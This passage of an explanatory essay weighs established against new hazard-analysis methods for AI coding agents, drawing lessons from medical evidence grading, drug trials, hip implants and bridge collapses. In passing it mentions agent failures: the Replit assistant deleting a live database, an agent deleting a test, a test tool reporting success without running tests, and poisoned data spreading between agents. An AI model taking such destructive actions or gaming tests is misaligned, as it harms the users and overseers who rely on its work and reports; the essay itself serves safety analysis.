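The recommendation is also cautious. VDA's members don't have to follow it, and VDA states that following it does not free anyone from liability. VDA rates each method's relevance to each phase of development and often advises combining several. A company can therefore add STPA while keeping FMEA, which avoids the dispute over replacing FMEA but adds work.

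### Standards for AI and agents

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is neutral about using AI at SIL 1, the least strict level, and does not recommend it at higher levels. The rating covers AI used inside a safety system, such as one that shuts down a machine, not methods for analyzing AI. The committee wrote it long before today's agents existed, so it isn't evidence about how they behave. The caution still makes sense, though, because a developer who can't test a model for billions of hours needs another good reason to trust it with people's lives.

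ISO and IEC have since dealt with the question in more detail in *Artificial intelligence*, a 73-page technical report on functional safety and AI systems released in January 2024, with an annex on how IEC 61508 applies. A technical report contains no requirements, only information, so a company can't be certified against it. ISO and IEC also published a standard for AI terminology in 2022 and guidance on managing AI risks in 2023.

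The car industry has gone further in one respect, because it has a formal standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for systems that behave unsafely even though nothing has malfunctioned, for example when a camera system misinterprets an image. The standard reflects the idea behind STPA that harm doesn't require a broken part. VDA finds the standard useful for machine learning but notes that companies apply it inconsistently and have fewer tools for it than for older safety standards. VDA's own volume also includes AI models among the software that engineers should analyze.

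None of the ISO and IEC documents was written for a coding agent that merges its own changes, and an invoicing program is not a safety system in the sense of IEC 61508. More specific guidance for agents comes from groups such as OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance, which can publish quickly because they don't need the votes of national delegations. Companies can use these groups' lists and reports right away but don't have to, and a customer who asks whether an agent "meets the standard" may not have a particular standard in mind.

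### The case for slow standards

Slow committees protect industries from passing fashions. For example, if a regulator had made version 0.5 of OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities compulsory, companies would have had to keep using a list of agent features that OWASP had changed by version 0.8.

New methods also tend to reach a committee through people who gain from their success. The strongest claims for STPA and HAZCADS, for example, come from their developers. The developers may well be right, but a committee should ask for independent results. It should do the same for established methods, because consultants also sell FMEA courses and software.

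Testing new methods before adopting them can raise the proportion of adopted methods that are improvements. Suppose that people propose ten new methods in a decade and that two are better than the existing one. If a committee adopts all ten, 20 per cent of them will be improvements. Suppose instead that it adopts only the methods that pass a trial, which approves 80 per cent of the better methods and 10 per cent of the others. It will then adopt on average 1.6 better methods and 0.8 others, so about 67 per cent will be improvements.

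A committee that waits ten years gains nothing unless somebody tests the methods in the meantime. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that this seldom happens. They say companies commonly adopt a new idea before anyone has tested it, and researchers then elaborate on it and publish case studies instead of checking whether it works. One of their examples is STAMP, which they say has hardly changed since 2004 despite wide adoption and many case studies. They add that nobody has found a situation in which STAMP and FRAM make testably different predictions.

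The Stuttgart experiment and the nuclear industry's blind trials did test what analysts find with STPA, but those are few tests for two decades of use. A method's age is therefore a poor substitute for evidence, and a committee that wants to screen out methods that are merely fashionable needs to pay for trials or persuade others to run them.

### Preferring a method because it is new

Novelty bias is the opposite error of giving a method more weight than its evidence warrants because it is new. Supporters of a new method often describe older ones as cruder than they are, which makes the new one look more necessary. Underwood points out this tendency in accident research and tested one case of it.

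In the Swiss cheese model, a popular older way of explaining accidents, a system's defenses are slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some advocates of systems methods consider it too simple. Underwood analyzed a train derailment at Grayrigg in England with a method based on the Swiss cheese model, with AcciMap and with STAMP. He concluded that the older model could provide a systems analysis, and that the gap between research and practice might be smaller than advocates of the newer methods suggest. The comparison shows that a method can be more useful than its reputation suggests, but it covered only one accident, and Underwood and his supervisor did the analyses themselves, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

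Underwood also had six trainee investigators use STAMP after a simulated accident. They found that it was not easy enough to use and that its diagrams were not clear enough. Trainees have had little time to form habits, so an advocate of STAMP could not easily blame this result on resistance to change.

A team can also reverse the test for conservatism bias and ask whether people who favor the new method would accept the same evidence for an old one. Suppose somebody proposed new HAZOP guide words for agents and, like Huang with MAESTRO, offered only invented scenarios as evidence. A team that would reject the guide words but adopt MAESTRO should be able to explain why. It might answer that MAESTRO's lists include a threat the guide words would miss, such as an attack that spreads from poisoned data to other agents. This is a good reason because the team can check it against its own system.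 It would be weaker to answer that MAESTRO was made for agents, because a method can be made for agents and still miss most of their hazards.

In the interviews by Farooqi and colleagues, researchers preferred comprehensive systems methods, while practitioners wanted methods that were easy to use. These preferences partly reflect working conditions, since researchers need to publish something new and practitioners need to finish by a deadline. Participants in both the interviews and the focus groups saw benefits in using more than one method.

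### Evidence that neither side has

Good trials could settle much of this dispute between supporters of old and new methods, but there are few. Rae and colleagues write that safety science has no empirical basis for preferring any way of managing safety over another. They attribute this to a split among theorists who rarely produce testable claims, researchers who apply one theory without questioning it, and practitioners who follow standards and laws and seldom record what they learn in a usable form.

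They recommend studying ordinary work before proposing changes to it, and testing methods on real projects instead of worked examples. They advise against making accidents the main object of study, because accidents are rare, investigators have already filtered the facts, and almost any theory can explain an accident afterwards. This warning is fair for theories of why accidents happen, but it applies less to blind tests, in which analysts commit to a list of hazards before they learn what went wrong.

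Regulators in many industries require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Yet Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for their value poor. The main review of whether they work relied on interviews and on literature with very little systematic data. The three work at the University of York, where much of the early research on safety cases took place, so their criticism carries more weight than it would from a rival school. They add that poor evidence doesn't mean safety cases are ineffective, and that most other safety activities haven't been properly evaluated either.

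Habli and colleagues describe how another researcher, Graydon, tried to turn broad claims about safety cases into testable hypotheses. Each hypothesis is that a certain kind of argument gives a certain person more of some benefit than an alternative would. Habli and colleagues object that this leaves out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the argument. They also want researchers to study how a safety case changes what engineers do, and to compare rival explanations. Showing that safety cases have some effect would not be enough, because they cost money and so always affect a project somehow.

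A standards committee could write its recommendations in Graydon's form, with the system and setting added. "Use fault trees at SIL 3" would become a claim that, for a certain kind of shutdown system, engineers who use fault trees find more of the dangerous combinations of failures than engineers who spend the same time on another method. The committee would then know what evidence to look for and when to revise a recommendation.

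Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay to do the safety work on a large project twice just to compare methods. Cost is much less of an obstacle for the invoicing company. It could test the claim that, for a coding agent with write access, two developers who spend a day on STPA will prompt more worthwhile design changes than two who spend a day on FMEA. The second analysis would take two person-days, and a colleague who doesn't know which method produced which proposal could judge the results.

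## The same dispute in medicine

Doctors have long argued about whether to trust an old treatment, a new one, or a good theory of why a treatment should work. They can sometimes settle the argument with an experiment on thousands of patients, but nobody has managed a comparable experiment on safety analysis methods. The medical experiments have shown that people who relied on theory were sometimes wrong, as were people who relied on habit.

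### How medicine ranks evidence

Gordon Guyatt and his colleagues at McMaster University in Canada named evidence-based medicine in the early 1990s. Its followers rank evidence by how well it guards against mistakes about cause and effect. Randomized trials and reviews that combine them usually rank highest. Observational studies, in which researchers compare patients whose treatment they did not assign, rank below them. Expert opinion and reasoning from how the body works usually rank lowest.

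Trials rank high because chance decides who gets the treatment. People who choose to take a vitamin may also exercise more, just as owners who pay for a HAZOP may also pay for good maintenance. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

Many guideline writers now use a more flexible system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and observational evidence normally starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies had flaws, disagreed with each other or included too few patients, or if unfavorable results probably went unpublished. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says reviewers can also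 raise the rating for rigorous observational studies that show a large effect.

Another reason to lower the rating is indirectness, meaning the evidence comes from cases that differ from the one at hand. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) compares the question with the available studies on four points: population, intervention, what the intervention is compared with, and outcome. It lowers the rating by one level if a mismatch would probably change the size of the effect, or by two if the problem is severe.

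Differences in population usually matter little, because most treatments have similar relative effects in different groups of patients. Certain antibodies for covid-19 were one exception. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that they reduced deaths, but the omicron variant then took over, and in the laboratory the antibodies worked much less well against it. A guideline panel had no trials on patients with omicron. It decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence, because the variants they covered had largely disappeared, and it strongly recommended against the antibodies.

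The choice of comparison can make a new treatment look better than it is. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review of 49 American trials on a blood cancer. In seven, researchers started the control group on a treatment after evidence of a better one had been published, and drug companies were the main funders of all seven. The comparison in the payment study likewise gave MAESTRO an advantage over STRIDE, because the analysts using MAESTRO had more expertise.

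The most common problem is with the outcomes researchers measure. They often use a surrogate, something quicker or easier to observe than the outcome people care about, such as bone density instead of fractures. Experiments on safety analysis methods also use surrogates. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted safety requirements and Sulaman and colleagues counted hazards, but neither team could measure whether anyone would have been safer as a result.

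Indirect evidence can still be better than direct evidence. One group of reviewers wanted to know whether mechanical heart valves, which require long-term blood thinners, cause more bleeding in patients on dialysis. Studies of these patients provided only very low certainty, so the reviewers used five randomized trials in other patients, in which the blood thinner warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. They had moderate certainty in this evidence even after lowering its rating for indirectness. Similarly, a good experiment with ordinary software might be a better guide to a method than a weak demonstration with an agent.

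### An aircraft record applied to an agent

Suppose an aircraft maker has used FMEA on pumps and valves for forty years with few accidents, and a consultant cites this record to persuade the invoicing company to use FMEA on its coding agent. The company can assess the record using GRADE's four points.

| | The company's question | The aircraft record |
|---|---|---|
| Population | An agent whose behavior varies and changes with each new model | Pumps and valves that fail in well-known ways |
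| Intervention | Developers new to FMEA, with a few days to spend | Specialists with tables of failure rates and months to spend |
| Comparison | The same time spent on STPA, or on open discussion | None |
| Outcome | Less harm to customers | Few accidents, partly thanks to inspections and spare parts |

The record is observational and has no comparison group, so its certainty rating would start at low or worse. The difference in population is also serious, because a list of typical valve failures does not include deleting a test. The company would therefore have very low certainty that FMEA will reduce harm from the agent.

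Since GRADE rates each outcome separately, the company can also ask a narrower question, such as whether FMEA finds failures in ordinary components. The test tool that reports no errors after running no tests is much like a faulty sensor, so the aircraft record is more relevant here. Guyatt and colleagues reason similarly that a drug's benefits may not carry over from one disease to another, but its side effects often do.

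MAESTRO would do well on the population, because it is designed for agents, but Huang's invented scenarios contain no outcomes to rate.

Guyatt and colleagues prefer using very low certainty evidence to deciding with no evidence. They also cite a study in which most of the medical recommendations labelled "expert opinion" turned out to rest on indirect evidence. A standards committee that recommends FMEA for agents "based on experience" is probably relying on indirect evidence too, and it should state which machines the experience came from.

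GRADE's lenient treatment of population differences also calls for caution outside medicine. Doctors can assume that a drug works similarly in most patients because they have compared its effects in many groups. Nobody has made such comparisons for FMEA across pumps, hospital wards and agents.

### Drugs that corrected a warning sign

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths too. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, American regulators approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder, and researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in 1987.

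The researchers selected patients in whom one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats, and randomly assigned 1,498 of them to flecainide, a similar drug called encainide, or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

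The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. They ended a second trial, of a third drug, in 1992 because it also increased deaths.

Much of the theory was correct, since the extra beats did predict death and the drugs did suppress them. But suppressing the beats would not necessarily remove whatever was killing the patients, and in 1991 the researchers still could not explain why the drugs had caused so many deaths.

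The mismatch argument for STPA could fail in a similar way. Even if STPA reveals hazards that other methods miss, a team could spend so long drawing control diagrams that it never tests the agent, or it could list a thousand hazards and fix the wrong ones.

The trial's result then made doctors too cautious. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guideline writers extended the warning to other drugs of the same class and other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. Researchers also excluded such patients from later trials, which delayed evidence that could have tested the wider warning. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls the extension a major error of interpretation.

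The wider warning may still have been sensible at first, since a mistake could be fatal, but the guideline should have made clear that the warning rested on indirect evidence. Anyone who concludes from the payment study that STRIDE would miss a third of the threats to a coding agent is also applying a result beyond what was studied.

### Established treatments that failed their tests

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed ten years of original articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40 per cent), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, which they call a medical reversal. In 138 (38 per cent) it was better, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

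A later search covered more journals but only randomized trials. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13 per cent. Excluding the 1,373 trials of new practices, the share among trials of established ones was 24 per cent. Reviews of all the evidence confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no such review, so some of these practices may yet turn out to work.

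One of the reversals concerned wearable devices that track exercise. People in a weight-loss program lost significantly less weight if they had one. Another concerned the cancer drug bevacizumab, which cost 88,000 dollars a year per patient. American regulators approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew the approval in 2011 after further studies found that it did not help patients live longer.

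These figures don't mean that a quarter or 40 per cent of all medicine is useless, because researchers have more reason to test a practice they already doubt, and editors may like a surprising result. But even a much lower share would be a good reason not to treat long use as proof that a practice works. No one has run the equivalent test on FMEA, in which some teams use it and others spend the same time thinking without a method.

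Companies have little reason to pay for such tests of products that already sell. Only 9 per cent of the 396 reversals came from trials that industry alone had funded. Firms that sell FMEA training are in a similar position.

In the journal that Prasad and colleagues studied, 756 of 981 articles on a new practice (77 per cent) found it better than the existing one. That share probably overstates how often new treatments are better, because successes are easier to publish. According to *Consent revisited*, new treatments in randomized trials as a whole turn out better only a little over half the time, even though researchers test only those they have good reason to believe in. Those odds justify testing a promising new method, but not adopting it without a trial.

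### Hip implants approved by resemblance

American law requires clinical evidence for most high-risk medical devices. When Congress passed the law in 1976, it let some types already on the market take an easier route, known as 510(k). The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. According to *Beyond the 510(k)*, about 99 per cent of the more than 155,000 devices the FDA has allowed onto the market since 1976 took this route.

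One of them was the ASR XL, an artificial hip from the manufacturer DePuy in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its regulatory ancestors in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) and found 95 different devices. According to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, three features of the new hip each resembled something in an older device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The ancestry went back to three hips from before 1976, which manufacturers had discontinued because so many patients needed another operation.

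*Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) reports that surgeons implanted almost 100,000 hips from DePuy's ASR family. An Australian registry reported high failure rates in 2007. Two years later, the registry for England and Wales reported that 7.5 per cent of one version had needed replacing within three years, compared with an accepted limit of about 3 per cent. DePuy withdrew the hips worldwide in August 2010, though it denied in court that they were defective.

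The problem went beyond one manufacturer. *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), from Redberg's university, UCSF, reports that metal-on-metal hips often needed repair at least four times as frequently as traditional ones. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* describes a later study of more than 2,000 failed hips, in which the parts had worn more than laboratory tests before clearance had predicted. Since May 2016, the FDA has required full approval for metal-on-metal total hips, and none currently has that approval.

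Approval by resemblance is reasonable for small changes, because running a trial for every minor design change is impractical. But *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence supports only the conclusion that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as the older one. If the older device is dangerous, the new one can be just as dangerous. About 4.3 per cent of devices cleared this way relied on an older device with an ongoing recall, according to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*.

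Small risks also add up along a chain. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of introducing an important new hazard, the chance that ten steps introduce none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Long chains are common in some fields. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 77 new meshes, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, through 771 links to older ones.

The invoicing company could easily build such a chain. It might analyze its first agent carefully, then accept each new model because it seems similar to the last. It might also combine a model from one approved project with a test tool from another and the access rights of a third. Each part would have a good record, but nobody would have analyzed the combination.

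Sellers can also exploit a new product's resemblance to older ones. Manufacturers often got metal-on-metal hip implants approved as equivalent to established ones while advertising them as innovative, according to *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques*. A company should be suspicious of a vendor who does the same with an agent, describing it as ordinary software to the safety team and as revolutionary to everyone else.

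### Acting before the trials

Some patients would die if doctors always waited for trials. Smith and Pell (2003) satirized this insistence on trials in a BMJ paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They searched for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and invited the keenest supporters of evidence-based medicine to take part in one.

The joke works because parachutes have an enormous and immediate effect, and everyone knows what happens without one. Few treatments are like that. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues, 2018) found 35 practices that articles citing the joke had compared to a parachute. Researchers had tested 22 of them in trials, which showed a clear benefit for only six.

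Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 23 people to jump from a parked aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average jump was about 60 centimetres, and nobody in either group was hurt. People who faced a real fall had declined to take part, so the trial is an example of indirectness in the population.

No safety analysis method is likely to have an effect as obvious as a parachute's, because valves, inspectors and luck also prevent accidents. But some safeguards come close. If the agent has no password for the customer database, it can't use one to delete anything, so the company doesn't need a trial before taking the password away.

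Face masks were a harder case. In April 2020, Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues argued in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* that governments should encourage masks without waiting for better trials, because masks might slow a deadly epidemic and would probably do little harm. Martin, Hanna and Dingwall replied in *Urgency and uncertainty* (2020) that precaution also applies to masks, which could have unintended effects, such as making people careless about keeping their distance.

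Later trials did not fully vindicate either side. In Denmark, Bundgaard and colleagues randomly assigned about half of some 6,000 people to be advised to wear masks outside the home. After a month, 1.8 per cent of that group and 2.1 per cent of the others had caught the virus. The data were compatible with anything from a 46 per cent reduction in infection to a 23 per cent increase. The trial also measured only whether masks protect the wearer, but a main argument for them was that they protect other people.

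Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues came closer to the policy question in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (2022). They promoted masks in half of 600 villages in Bangladesh, which raised mask wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. The villagers knew which group they were in, which might have affected how they reported symptoms. The trial also could not show what would happen if everybody wore a mask.

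Acting early was defensible because masks were cheap and governments could change their advice. An extra day of hazard analysis is also cheap but, like masks, it can make people careless if they trust it too much.

### Evidence of mechanism

Some philosophers think evidence-based medicine undervalues knowledge of how things work. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that establishing a cause normally takes evidence both that it makes a difference to the effect and that some mechanism connects them. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2014) build on this in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, arguing that reviewers should assess evidence of mechanisms alongside trials instead of ranking it below them.

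Doctors used anesthetics successfully long before anyone could explain them, which is an obvious objection to the theory. Defenders can answer that doctors didn't need to know the details of a mechanism, only to have good reason to believe that one existed. This answer saves the theory but weakens it, because a very convincing trial may be a good reason to believe in a mechanism.

Jeremy Howick takes a position between the two camps in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011). He accepts reasoning from mechanisms as evidence if the chain from treatment to outcome has no important gaps and the reasoning accounts for the body's complexity. The case for the heart drugs would fail this test because nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats prevents deaths.

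GRADE's supporters rely on mechanisms more than their rankings suggest. Guyatt and colleagues call mechanistic reasoning "less secure" than direct evidence from patients. Yet the panel rejected the covid-19 antibodies after trials had shown that they worked. It relied on laboratory evidence about how the antibodies bind to the virus, which showed that the trial results no longer applied.

Howick's test is useful for the argument that a company should prefer STPA to FMEA for its agent. The argument needs a chain of at least five claims:

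1. The agent can do serious harm when no part has failed.
2. Teams using FMEA tend to overlook such harm.
3. Teams using STPA tend to find it.
4. Finding it leads them to change the design.
5. The change prevents the harm.

The Replit assistant's deletion of a live database is good evidence for the first claim. The Stuttgart experiment and the nuclear trials provide some support for the third, though none of them involved agents. The second has much less support, since Beer's FMEA of the car's brakes included software errors and an attacker. Doshi and colleagues supported the fifth for one narrow agent by checking their rules in a formal model. The fourth seems almost untested, although the invoicing company could easily test it by counting which hazards on each list lead to a change in the code.

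### Faster trials and staged trials

The RECOVERY trial in Britain is strong evidence that reliable results don't have to take years. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford designed it in March 2020 to test possible treatments for people in hospital with covid-19. It enrolled its first patient nine days after they drafted the plan. Hospital staff entered only essential information on short online forms, and several treatments shared one comparison group.

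On 5 June, the researchers announced that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were already prescribing, did not reduce deaths. After 28 days, 27.0 per cent of patients given the drug had died, compared with 25.0 per cent of those given usual care. Eleven days later, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients given dexamethasone, 482 died (22.9 per cent), compared with 1,110 of the 4,321 given usual care (25.7 per cent).

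Theory alone could not have settled whether steroids would help. They calm the inflammation that can destroy the lungs, but they might also help the virus by weakening the immune system. Each idea may have been right for different patients. Among people on ventilators, deaths fell from 41.4 to 29.3 per cent with steroids, while patients who needed no oxygen got no benefit and may have done slightly worse.

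The speed came from preparation and scale. Britain had a national health service with many hospitals that could follow one simple plan, and the epidemic brought them thousands of patients within weeks. Researchers who study safety analysis methods could prepare in a similar way by keeping design documents, trained judges and a scoring procedure ready. As soon as a new type of agent appears, they could give it to teams using different methods.

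Surgery offers a model for methods that are still changing. Surgeons modify a new operation as they learn it, so an early trial may test a version that they soon abandon. In *No surgical innovation without evaluation* (2009), McCulloch, Altman and colleagues set out the IDEAL framework, whose name stands for its five stages:

1. **Idea:** surgeons try the operation on one or a few patients and report what happened.
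2. **Development:** they refine it on a small series, and report every case in order and every change to the technique.
3. **Exploration:** more surgeons use it on more patients, measure how long it takes to learn, and agree on what the operation consists of.
4. **Assessment:** they compare it with the existing treatment, preferably in a randomized trial.
5. **Long-term study:** registries watch for rare and late problems.

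MAESTRO is somewhere between the first two stages. Its users have published demonstrations, but they chose which systems to report. The next step would be for a few teams to publish every MAESTRO analysis they do, including those that found nothing useful, and to record each change they make to the threat lists. STPA is further along in other industries, but its use on agents is also at an early stage.

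With a staged approach, companies don't have to choose between banning a new method and adopting it everywhere. They can use it on a small scale while they collect the evidence that would justify wider use. The Australian hip registry also shows that the last stage is valuable, but only if somebody acts on the warning.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers can test a safety analysis method by giving the same design to ten teams at once without harming anybody. Doctors don't have this advantage, because they can't repeat a patient's heart attack to compare treatments.

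Researchers comparing safety analysis methods are worse off than medical researchers in most other respects. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies using FMEA on an agent had a serious incident within a year, and that STPA would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The RECOVERY trial compared more than 6,000 patients for one drug, while the Stuttgart experiment had nine team analyses. Counting hazards instead of incidents makes a small study feasible, but it replaces the outcome that matters with a surrogate.

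A method also depends on the people using it far more than a pill depends on the doctor who prescribes it. In this it is more like surgery or the exercise programs that hospitals offer heart patients. Guyatt and colleagues note that researchers described such programs so poorly that clinics offered something substantially different from what had worked in trials. If a study reports only that "the team used STPA", another company can't know how much training, time and expert help it would need to get the same result.

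Agents also change between studies. Medicine has the same problem with devices such as glucose monitors, which have improved so quickly that much of the evidence concerns obsolete versions. Guideline writers either exclude the older studies or include them with a lower rating. Agent developers may release several new models in a year, so excluding older studies would often leave none.

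## The same dispute in engineering

Engineers can rarely run trials like those in medicine, so they learn mostly from individual failures. One failure is poor evidence of how often a method goes wrong, but it can show in detail why the method failed in that case.

### Bridges that outgrew their design methods

In 1977, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They were most interested in a few large bridges. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* lists these as the Dee in Britain (1847), the Tay in Scotland (1879), Quebec (1907), Tacoma Narrows in the United States (1940), and steel box-girder bridges in Wales and Australia (about 1970). Each time, the engineers had applied an accepted design method to a larger or lighter bridge than before. An effect that earlier designers could safely neglect had become large enough to bring the bridge down.

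Suppose the main load on a beam grows with the square of its length, and a neglected effect grows with the fourth power. If the neglected effect is 1 per cent of the main load on a 10-metre beam, it is 9 per cent on a 30-metre beam, and the two are equal on a 100-metre beam. An engineer who had built fifty 10-metre beams without a failure would have no evidence from them that the neglected effect matters on longer ones.

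The Dee bridge carried a railway on cast-iron beams. The engineer Henry Petroski explains in American Scientist (2004) that builders seldom cast beams longer than about 9 metres. For longer spans they joined several end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. The Dee's spans were the longest of this type, at almost 30 metres. The government inspector who approved the bridge in 1846 disliked the design, but virtually admitted that he had done so because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. It collapsed the next year, just after workers had added gravel to the roadbed. The beams had buckled sideways, and the ties had made the buckling worse by compressing and bending them.

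The inspector made the mistake Littlewood and Strigini warn about. The earlier bridges were shorter, so they did not belong to the same pool.

### Tacoma Narrows

By the 1930s, leading designers of suspension bridges relied on deflection theory, which treats the cables and the deck as carrying the load together. Heavy cables and a heavy deck are hard to pull out of shape, so a long, heavy bridge needs less stiffening than engineers once thought. Leon Moisseiff applied the theory to the Manhattan Bridge in New York, which opened in 1909. Othmar Ammann later used it to justify leaving out nearly all the deck stiffening on the George Washington Bridge.

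*Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) describes how the theory came to be used at Tacoma. Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state of Washington, had designed a conventional bridge with stiffening trusses 7.6 metres deep, at an estimated cost of 11 million dollars. By most accounts, the federal agency that was to help pay for it found the cost excessive. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders only 2.4 metres deep, and the project went ahead with 6.4 million dollars. The bridge's main span of about 850 metres was 72 times its width, an unprecedented ratio.

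Three engineers reviewed the design in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses, but they had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They wrote that deflection theory had proved "beyond doubt" that the only limit on how narrow a bridge could be was how much sway in the wind drivers would tolerate. They cited the George Washington Bridge as a striking example of a bridge that needed no stiffening truss. But its deck weighed about 46 tonnes per metre, according to Brady, and the deck at Tacoma weighed less than 9. The theory relied on weight to keep a bridge stiff, so the heavier bridge was only indirect evidence for the Tacoma design.

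Another reviewer, who admitted that he was not qualified to check the design, recommended considering a wider bridge. The state kept Moisseiff's proportions.

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rippled in the wind during construction and after it opened in July 1940, and people drove across for the thrill. Even Clark Eldridge, an engineer who had objected to the design, told a newspaper that the motion was harmless. A professor at the University of Washington tested a model in a wind tunnel and recommended rounded edges to deflect the wind, and the state ordered the steel. On 7 November, before workers could install it, the rippling turned to twisting in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. The roadway tilted 45 degrees one way and then the other until most of the main span fell into the water.

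The federal board that investigated found that the bridge was "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" that engineers usually considered (reprinted in Griggs, 2022). Static forces are steady ones, such as the deck's weight or a constant push from the wind. But as a flexible deck twists, it changes the flow of air around it, and the air can then twist it further. Deflection theory did not cover this, so engineers could do every calculation correctly and still miss it.

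Earlier engineers had known that wind was dangerous. It destroyed several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling gave the Brooklyn Bridge stiff trusses and diagonal cables partly for this reason. Such bridges stood up so well that his successors stopped worrying about wind. According to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history from Washington State's transport department, they came to see trusses mainly as protection against traffic and temperature. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, wrote that the old difficulties "had simply been forgotten".

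This history supports some respect for established practice. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's conventional design believe it would have survived the wind that destroyed Moisseiff's. Eldridge's deep trusses protected against a hazard that the newer theory left out, whether or not he had that hazard in mind. Before dropping an old method or safeguard, a team should find out what it was originally for.

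After the collapse, engineers kept deflection theory and added an analysis of how the wind would make the deck move. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has trusses 10 metres deep and gratings that let the wind through. WSDOT reports that bridges built with federal money now need a wind-tunnel test. Experts still disagree about exactly how the wind brought the first bridge down, but engineers didn't have to settle this before building a stiffer one.

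The invoicing company could run into a similar problem of scale. Suppose its agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of misunderstanding the task at each step, and one misunderstanding spoils the result. The chance of a spoiled result is then about 1 per cent on a task of ten steps, but 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, on a task of 1,000 steps. The company could therefore learn little about long tasks from months of good work on short ones.

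### A collapse every thirty years?

Sibly and Walker noticed that the collapses they studied were about 30 years apart, with gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. They suggested that this might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with what the previous one knew, but they offered the interval as a point for discussion, not a serious finding.

Petroski went further and speculated in the early 1990s that another major failure was due around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. Designers were making these bridges much longer, and their cables were shaking in unexpected ways. No such collapse occurred. In 2004 Petroski proposed that two footbridges fit the pattern instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. Both had swayed so much under pedestrians that the authorities closed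 them within days of opening. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse* that this "might still be in the range". He later excluded it because the cause was undersized steel plates, not a new kind of behavior.

A prediction is hard to refute if it has several years' leeway and can count a swaying footbridge as a success. It is also not very surprising that someone could find five regularly spaced dates among 143 accidents. The last date even covers two collapses within months of each other, which killed 39 people according to Firth's *Learning from history*.

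Sibly and Walker's explanation of the collapses is more convincing than the timing, but it has a weakness too, because they started from accidents. Judging how risky it is to extend a design method also requires counting the extensions that went well, such as cable-stayed bridges, where engineers noticed the shaking, fitted dampers and went on building longer spans. Many bridges also fail for different reasons. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes an American database in which failures peaked in 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded.

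Still, *Failed Bridges* (Happy Pontist, 2010), a review of Scheer's book on bridge failures, quotes him as finding hardly any modern failure that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Some of the failures happened because nobody had considered a possibility. If Scheer is right, a team with an extra week should usually spend it looking for missing hazards instead of refining the scores of those already on its list.

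### The Boeing 787 battery

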